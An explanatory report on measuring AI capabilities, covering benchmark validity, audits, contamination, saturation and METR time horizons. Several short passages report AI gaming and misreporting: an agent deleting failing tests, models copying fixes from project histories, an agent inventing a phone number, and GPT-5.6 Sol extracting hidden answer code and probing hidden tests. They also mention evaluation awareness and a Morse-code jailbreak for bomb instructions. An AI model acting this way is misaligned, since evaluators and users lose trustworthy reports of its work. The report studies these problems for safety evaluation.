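# Why the capabilities of AI systems are hard to measure and model, and what that means for safeguards

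## What does it mean to measure or model what an AI system can do?

Most AI systems that companies sell and governments try to regulate today are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input (a question, say) into an output (an answer) using a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers choose the network's overall design and collect a huge body of text, images or practice problems. They then run a procedure that sets the weights automatically, adjusting them again and again to bring the outputs closer to the ones they want. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions.

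The programmer of an ordinary program, such as a tax calculator, writes a rule for each level of income, so anyone who can read the code can work out what the program will do with a given salary. The developers of a neural network know its design, its data and its training procedure, but none of these contains a list of what the finished network can do. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) argues that because developers derive a model from examples and expect it to make occasional mistakes, one wrong answer does not prove a fault, and it makes sense to record how often the model fails at each kind of behaviour.

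The makers of a model find out what it can do largely by trying it, and they may find out late. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the testing organisation METR, that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

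### Measuring, predicting and explaining

Someone who asks what a model can do may want a measurement, a prediction or an explanation. Evidence that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

A measurement is about how a system performs now. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's coding agents (models that work through a task on their own, with tools) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four working hours, up from 23% in March. A prediction is about results nobody has observed yet, such as the agents' success rate next spring or on a kind of research they have never attempted. An explanation identifies the internal process that produces the behaviour. The same agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users, but these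 percentages don't show what inside the network causes the gap.

"Modelling" a system (which people also call a model) here means predicting and explaining its behaviour. Both require more than a test score. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes reporting how well a system did on a particular test from trying to find the hidden factors behind the result. Evaluators can never observe those factors directly, so they have to infer them from many different tasks, each of which draws on several abilities. To do this, they need some prior idea of how the ability they want to measure affects performance.

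### Capability, propensity and reliability

A home cook can make a cheese soufflé if she has a good oven, a tested recipe and a free afternoon. This is her capability, what she can do under the most favourable conditions anyone could give her. On a normal weekday she makes pasta. This is her propensity, what she tends to do in a given setting, regardless of what else she could do. When she attempts the soufflé, it rises seven times out of ten. This is her reliability, how consistently she succeeds at something within her capability.

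The same three words apply to AI systems, though usage in the literature varies. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". That definition makes reliability part of capability, which suits a buyer, who has little use for an assistant that succeeds one time in ten. But it is a poor fit for assessing danger, because a person who wants to break into a computer network can run a model many times and needs only one attempt to work. For that purpose, occasional success has to count as a capability.

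Propensity matters because ability alone does not settle behaviour. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe an AI system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. It produces poor assignments although it could produce the best ones. They also give the distinction a mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard formula from educational testing:

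P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance of success changes with the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half, and more ability always raises it. With a propensity, both too much and too little can do harm, so its formula multiplies a rising curve by a falling one to give a hill-shaped curve with the ideal range in the middle. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A system that is too averse to risk takes the certain $10, and one that is not averse enough takes the 1% chance of $500, so both miss the option with the highest average value.

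Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of language models towards or away from particular tendencies, such as risk aversion, and fitted the formula to their answers. They used easy multiple-choice questions so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, and propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone. This is decent evidence that propensities and capabilities are separate quantities, but weaker evidence about what a model does when nobody is steering it. The work is also at an early stage. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which notes that the EU's code of practice for AI developers suggests considering propensities, is still assembling the scales needed to study tendencies beyond the original four.

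### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, the visible result, from competence, the underlying ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction for language. "Capability" here means something close to competence, which can be hard to infer from performance. If a cook's soufflé collapses, she may not know how to make one, or her oven's thermostat may be broken. If she serves a perfect soufflé, she may have made it or bought it.

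Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, shows how the distinction changed the study of infants. Babies drop their toys with no sign of concern, as if they did not know that unsupported things fall. Psychologists suspected that poor hand control was to blame, so they devised a test that didn't require using the hands. They showed infants objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. The infants had the knowledge, but the earlier test was unsuitable for revealing it.

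*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether language models are sensitive to grammar. One method was to show a model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which was better. The other was to check which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Models often did better on the second method. A model that answers the question wrongly may therefore track grammar well and lack only the separate skill of answering questions about it.

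A model can also pass a test without having the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that answers addition problems from a giant table of memorised sums. It would score well on any problem in the table but have no competence at addition, because it could not solve a new one. They argue that researchers are quick to suspect shortcuts of this kind and much slower to ask whether a failure came from the test. This habit is well-intentioned, since people do attribute human qualities to chatbots far too readily. But in tests for dangerous capabilities, taking a failure at face value is the more serious error, because the tester may declare a model harmless when it is not.

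The opposite risk is explaining away any failure by blaming the test. Firestone's answer is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its syntax, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

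### An evaluation from start to finish

A tester might want to know whether a model can repair faults in software. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, divides this work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more detail on what goes wrong during the process. It is a guide from NAAIMES, a network whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

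The tester first chooses the tasks, usually by taking an existing benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. In this example, the benchmark contains 200 bugs from public software projects. The model may have seen the bugs and their fixes during training and be able to recall the answers. One remedy is to keep the test secret, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that does this. Even if the test is secret, fixing these 200 bugs may not measure the ability the tester has in mind, which is the problem of construct validity.

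The next component is the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. A language model by itself only produces text; the harness lets it open files, edit them and run commands. Unclear instructions can make a capable model fail, and so can the company that hosts it. NAAIMES warns that different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance.

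The tester then runs the model on every fault several times, say five. With a single run, they could easily mistake luck for ability, since outputs vary even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. How much they vary depends on the task. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* reports that a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. Results for each question were fairly consistent from run to run on the set of word problems about small tables, but less consistent on the set about the validity of logical arguments. The averages did not show this difference.

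Scoring can go wrong even when each software project has automatic tests that a proper repair should pass. An agent may delete the failing test without fixing the fault, and the score will count this as a success unless someone reads the record of the run. Essays and medical advice have no such tests. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) lists other ways to score answers, including expert judges, comparison with a reference answer, and another language model as the judge. NAAIMES recommends checking a model's verdicts against human ones on a representative sample.

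The tester must also decide how to combine the five attempts into a score. If a model has a 20% chance of repairing each fault on each independent attempt, its average score is 20%. The same model's expected score is 67% if one success in five is enough to count a fault as repaired, and 6% if at least three of the five must succeed. The 67% is nearest to a measure of capability and the 6% is closer to a measure of reliability, so readers can't interpret a reported percentage without knowing how the attempts were combined.

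Last, the tester draws a conclusion, and the usual mistake is to claim more than the test supports. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only these 200 faults, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar faults. An average of 20% may be exact for the benchmark, but as an estimate for all similar faults it has a 95% margin of up to about 5.5 percentage points either way, and that holds only if the 200 are a fair sample. These statistics cannot correct for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change its behaviour. A model may have this awareness without showing it, according to NAAIMES, and researchers do not yet know how to measure it in that case.

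### Safeguards

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm from an AI system. NAAIMES uses the word more narrowly, for technical measures that stop users from drawing harmful information or actions out of a model, but rules about who may use the model serve the same purpose. The main kinds are these:

- Refusal training, in which developers train the model itself to decline harmful requests.
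- Filters, separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out, and block some of it.
- Access limits, which restrict a model or some of its functions to approved users, or delay its release.
- Sandboxes and permissions, which confine an agent to an isolated environment or require a person's approval before certain actions.
- Monitoring, in which people or software watch for signs of misuse or misbehaviour and intervene.
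- Security for the weights, since anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

All of these safeguards have drawbacks. A strict filter on chemistry blocks students as well as poisoners, and requiring approval for every action makes an agent much less useful. Developers therefore try to match the protection to the danger, which requires estimating what the model can do. A special filter for chemical weapons requests adds little protection if the model cannot help a trained chemist make a weapon, but refusal training alone may be far too weak if it can. Several developers have written this reasoning into policy as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. The choice of safeguard also depends on the kind of ability. A model that gives dangerous advice calls for filters, while an agent that can break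 into other computers also calls for confinement.

Safeguards depend on estimates of what a model can do, but they also complicate those estimates. A model trained to refuse may score close to zero on a test of dangerous knowledge because it declines to answer. The score then reflects its propensity to refuse, and anyone who finds a way past the refusals can still get the knowledge. NAAIMES therefore tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off during a test, justify the choice, and document any attempts to get around the safeguards.

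## Do the tests measure the abilities they are named after?

If a model fails a test of dangerous knowledge only because it refuses to answer, the test does not measure its knowledge. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists coined the term in the 1950s because they had the same problem with personality tests.

### A test of anxiety and a test of arithmetic

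This question hardly arises for some tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, mention an employer who tests workers with blocks. He wants to know whether the scores predict something he cares about, such as job performance, and he can check that directly. A teacher who wants to know how many of this term's 300 spellings her class has learned can pick 30 at random. But nobody has a perfect measure of anxiety to check a new test against, or a complete list of anxious behaviours to sample from.

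Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) This correlation is enough to show that X predicts sweating, but not that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. Deciding between the two explanations requires evidence that fits one better than the other. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results fit anxiety much better than ambition.

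The same reasoning applies to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems. Its makers present it as a probe of language models' informal reasoning. A model's short answer counts as right only if it exactly matches the reference answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that a correct answer takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logical reasoning, so a wrong one could come from a weakness in any of them. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator to reduce the role of arithmetic, but other testers may not, which would change what their scores mean. Right answers are ambiguous too. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because they had met some of the originals in training. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school maths questions, but they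 are more doubtful about the more impressive claim that it tests logical reasoning.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also looked at how often benchmark makers take precautions against such problems. They began with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, an expert answered questions about what the benchmark was for, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its authors claimed. Two experts independently reviewed a random 46 articles. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the percentages below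 are approximate.

About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, often because researchers disagree about terms such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, all the questions came from easily available data, and in another 27.0%, some did. Convenient questions can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a model that does well on it may still fail with larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and only 53.4% gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

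These figures count missing precautions, and the review does not estimate how inaccurate any score is. A benchmark may still be good even if its authors never argued for its validity. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

The eight recommendations follow from the gaps. Benchmark makers should:

- define the ability and its parts;
- keep other skills from affecting the score;
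- choose tasks that represent the whole range;
- state the limits of any data they reuse;
- check whether models have seen the questions;
- report uncertainty;
- study the mistakes models make;
- explain why the test supports the conclusions they draw from it.

### Separating ability from size

Averaging many benchmarks to compensate for the faults in each can still mislead. Suppose a school gives the same tests in arithmetic, spelling and drawing to all its pupils, aged 5 to 15. The older children do better at everything, so the three sets of scores rise and fall together. Averaging them produces a ranking that is largely by age and does not reveal the seven-year-old who is exceptional at arithmetic.

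Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that size affects language models' test scores much as age affects people's. Models with more weights do better on almost everything. Psychologists usually use the latent factor model, which looks for a few hidden abilities that would explain the pattern in many test scores. Applied to language models, it tends to find one dominant "ability" that is mostly a stand-in for size. Computer scientists use observational scaling laws, which condense benchmark scores into a few numbers and use these to predict performance on new tasks. This method has the same problem, and it also ignores measurement error, so it treats quirks of particular benchmarks as facts about the models.

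Kearns's structured capabilities model puts the quantities in a causal order:

size → capabilities → benchmark scores, with measurement error

In this model, a system's size influences its capabilities but is separate from them. The capabilities influence the scores, and the model allows for a gap between the two caused by faults in the tests. When Kearns fitted the model to results from a public leaderboard of language models, it explained the scores better than the latent factor model, on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method.

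The second result matters more, because a flexible statistical model can fit old data well and still be wrong. But the method requires knowing each AI model's size, which the leading companies mostly keep secret. Combining scores also cannot remove an error that the benchmarks share. If a model was trained on the answers to five mathematics benchmarks, all five scores will overstate its ability, and so will their average.

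### Auditing the questions

Some measurement error comes from faults in the questions themselves, and auditors have counted these in three prominent benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix. It succeeds if its code passes a set of hidden tests, most of which programmers wrote to check the original human fix. OpenAI created this version in 2024 because many problems in an earlier one were unfair. Three experts reviewed each candidate problem.

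Many faults remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one problem requires a function called "get_annotation", but the description never gives that name, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not requested. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three faults.

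The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, so it doesn't show that most of the benchmark is faulty. But the audit did find about 82 faulty problems out of 500, so at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty and a model could fairly be expected to pass at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure improvement. The audit could not reveal how many problems were too easy to pass, because it looked only at failures.

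OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had presented as more realistic and harder to pass from memory, but later withdrew the recommendation. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

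OpenAI's own models compete on this benchmark, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's counts are higher partly because they include tasks with tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. Without those tasks, its two counts fall to roughly 23% and 25%.

Pass rates on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although only about 70% of its tasks are sound. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Weak tests help explain how models scored this high, and some models may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because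 some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had even more errors. In October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the corrected version, released in June, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, yet the error rate was about four times Epoch's cautious estimate. A benchmark that nobody has audited may have a similar share of errors.

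### Contamination

Contamination happens when a model's training data includes the questions or answers of a test. Like a student who has seen an exam paper in advance, the model can then score higher even without having memorised the test. Developers can contaminate a model without meaning to, because they train on vast amounts of public text and code, which can include popular benchmarks and discussions of them.

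OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified by using GPT-5 to prompt three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It gave GPT-5 each problem and its solution, and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. All three models reproduced parts of some problems or solutions. Google's model, given little more than a problem's identification number, reproduced details of the description and the exact change that fixed the fault.

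Contamination is especially harmful when the questions are flawed. A solution to one SWE-bench problem passes only if it adds an option named "edit_only", which the description does not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the real project had added an option of that name at about that time. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On such problems, a high score is better evidence of memory than of programming skill.

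Keeping questions private helps, though someone usually has access to them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, from the original version of Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from that access, they should do better on the 28. But Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld ones, a difference Epoch judged not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against contamination, because the groups are small and the withheld problems may have been easier.

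### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, became saturated in 14 months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems (31%), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 problems (97.6%), and it later solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

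The test changed along the way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch let models use ten times as much text per problem. The June 2026 correction removed seven Tier 4 problems and changed twelve. Even if GPT-5.4 Pro had kept credit for all 18 problems it had solved and also solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have scored 30 out of 41, or 73%. So the correction can't explain the rest of the rise to 97.6%, which most plausibly came from better models.

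A saturated benchmark still establishes a minimum level of ability, but it can't show further progress. A much better mathematician than Astra could solve only one more problem. AI systems can also saturate a benchmark without mastering the subject. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post about earlier models, objects that FrontierMath uses only problems whose answer is a number or another expression that a computer can easily check, and argues that such problems usually require different skills from other mathematics.

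### How far off can a score be?

Even a benchmark with perfect questions gives an uncertain score, because it contains only a sample of the tasks its makers care about. The standard error is the typical size of the resulting mistake. For a proportion p of correct answers on n independent questions, it is approximately:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that gets 30 out of 50 questions right scores 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 7 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 46% to 74%. If another model scores 70% on a different set of 50 questions, the standard error of the difference is over 9 points, so the 10-point lead could easily be luck. Giving both models the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise. Using 200 questions would halve the standard error of each score, but hard questions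 are expensive to write, and Tier 4 of FrontierMath has fewer than 50.

Variation between runs adds to this uncertainty. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six, so it solved eight different problems in total.

Broken questions add an error that the formula does not cover. If a share b of the questions is broken, and a model gets credit on a fraction g of those, then:

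score = (1 − b) × (true success rate) + b × g

Suppose 5 of the 50 questions are broken. If the tests for those 5 reject every answer, the model that scored 60% solved 30 of the 45 sound questions, or 67%. If they accept any answer, it solved 25 of 45, or 56%. So five bad questions can shift the estimate by about as much as the standard error. Adding more questions of the same quality would shrink the standard error but would not reduce the error from broken questions.

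Broken questions can also reverse a ranking. If one question in ten is broken, a model that solves 90% of the sound questions and has memorised the answers to the broken ones is likely to score 91%. A better model that solves 98% of the sound questions but has memorised no answers is likely to score 88%. Such reversals are most likely near the top of a benchmark, where real differences are small.

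### The case for benchmarks

All models answer the same flawed questions, so the errors often affect their scores in similar ways and leave their order intact. Backlist's digest of AI posts, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, relays Epoch's finding that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. A company choosing between two models would have made much the same decision before the audit as after it.

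People can also repair flawed benchmarks, and AI systems are making this easier. Epoch and OpenAI both used models to find suspicious questions, which people then checked. Without a benchmark, the evidence is often worse. A developer that announces its model has proved a theorem may not say how many other theorems the model tried or how much help it had. By contrast, Adamczewski and Bloom gave every model the same problems and budget, allowed no human help, and required a proof that software could verify.

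A test can become better than the rough judgments that first supported it, as Cronbach and Meehl show with the thermometer. People first trusted it because its readings roughly matched how hot things felt. It then turned out to be more consistent than touch, and eventually a theory of heat explained why it worked. Benchmarks are also consistent, but no comparable theory explains why they would work.

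Still, this defence works better for comparing models than for deciding on safeguards. A developer who needs to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon gains little from knowing that it ranks second. The decision depends on the model's absolute level of ability, and broken questions and contamination distort estimates of that level more than they distort rankings.

Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises advice from Greg Burnham, an Epoch researcher, that designers of new benchmarks must now give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who outperform the models.

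### Open-world evaluations

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose replacing short, easily graded tasks with open-world evaluations, which give an AI agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting with real users or services. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and experts read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a single score.

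They offer this as a supplement to benchmarks, which they think can either overstate or understate ability. Developers can train on any task defined precisely enough to grade automatically, so scores can rise faster than useful ability. A capable agent may also fail a task because a website requires it to prove that it is human. Evaluators can sort out such problems when they run a single task, but a benchmark with hundreds of tasks has too many to sort out.

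For their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. A coding benchmark would have tested only the programming, but the agent also had to supply a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention when it forgot where it had stored some login details. The trial cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on developing the app. Almost all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also invented a phone number for the reviewers, which was visible in the record of the trial but would not have shown up in a pass-or-fail score.

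The method has considerable weaknesses, many of which Kapoor and colleagues list. With so few runs, luck can affect the results more than differences between agents do, so the method can't rank models well. Another team may be unable to repeat the result, since websites change and an agent may later find a published solution. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved on its own. Reading the record takes expertise and time, and reviewers may miss behaviour in a record of hundreds of millions of tokens (fragments of text).

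In judging danger, even occasional success counts as a capability, so the method is most informative when the agent succeeds. A single failure is much weaker evidence, because another attempt might have worked. Testers also can't responsibly run real-world trials of some of the abilities that worry governments most, such as attacking a power grid.

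## Can capability be put on a single scale?

An open-world evaluation can reveal a lot about how one agent does one job, but it can't show how much better this year's models are than last year's. Ordinary benchmarks can show this only until they saturate, and a score on FrontierMath, for example, can't be compared directly with a score on the test that replaces it. A common scale would let people follow progress over many years, and a regulator could in principle write a number from it into a rule.

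Two such scales have become prominent. METR measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Epoch AI infers the difficulty of benchmarks from how well AI models do on them.

### Timing people

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. The first version, from March 2025, used 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR took them from three sets because no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. The sets are 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST that take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven AI research problems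 that take at least eight hours. One of METR's tasks, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies without changing what it does, takes a programmer about eight hours, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

To get the human times for HCAST, METR paid 140 engineers, who made 563 attempts. Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon calculation used 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. METR does not have a measured time for every task. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that human times for the long tasks are more often guesses.

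### Fitting the curve

METR then runs an AI agent on the tasks and records its successes and failures. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the next step is to fit a logistic curve, which is the same S-shaped curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used for capabilities. In this case the formula is:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from ten hours to twenty. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Researchers estimate h and β by finding the pair of values that makes the recorded successes and failures most probable.

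Suppose a model attempts 60 tasks, ten of each length, with these invented results:

| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Success rate on the fitted curve | 90% | 79% | 61% | 39% | 21% | 10% |

The best fit has β = 0.89 and h = 85 minutes, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. No task in the set takes 85 minutes, which is halfway between one hour and two on a logarithmic scale. Two hours is half a doubling above 85 minutes, so the value for two-hour tasks is σ(−0.5 × 0.89) = σ(−0.445) ≈ 39%.

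The 85 minutes is how long the tasks take a person; the model itself may finish in five. The result also doesn't mean that the model can do every task of that length. It may always succeed at half of them and always fail at the others, or succeed at each one half the time, and the curve would look the same. The time also depends on who the person is. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist in the field could be up to ten times faster. A model with a ten-hour horizon might therefore save a specialist only an hour of work.

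Lee gives published horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 7.5 times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months.

A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that this exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic formula, because solving one more task is nearly enough to keep a new model on the trend line. This is partly right, since on a logarithmic scale each extra success multiplies the horizon instead of adding a fixed number of minutes. But the formula does not determine how many more tasks each new model solves or how many months pass before its release, so horizons would stop growing if models stopped improving.

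### Running out of long tasks

If a stronger model took the same 60 invented tasks and succeeded at 10, 10, 9, 9, 8 and 6 in each group, from shortest to longest, its fitted horizon would be about 11 hours, although no task takes more than 8. One more success on an 8-hour task would raise that horizon to 16 hours, whereas it would raise the weaker model's only from 85 minutes to 92. The stronger model's horizon is much more sensitive to one result because its fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, where a slight change in slope moves the crossing a long way.

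METR has this problem with real models. Its estimates become much less certain when a model nears the top of its task suite. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 66. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 hours or 20. So although Opus 4.6 was above the earlier trend line, nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the measurement was off.

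More long tasks would help narrow the intervals. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which made the intervals narrower. But long tasks are expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and experienced programmers with jobs are unlikely to have a month to spare.

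A stricter standard of success also postpones the problem. In the invented example, one more success raises the stronger model's 80% horizon only from 3.7 hours to 4.3, because the model has attempted tasks around that length. Some commentators said Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart in May 2026, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement if the standard is 80% or 95%.

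### Three values for one model

Fragile estimates become much less reliable when testers can't agree on what counts as a success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

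METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | outside the suite's reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

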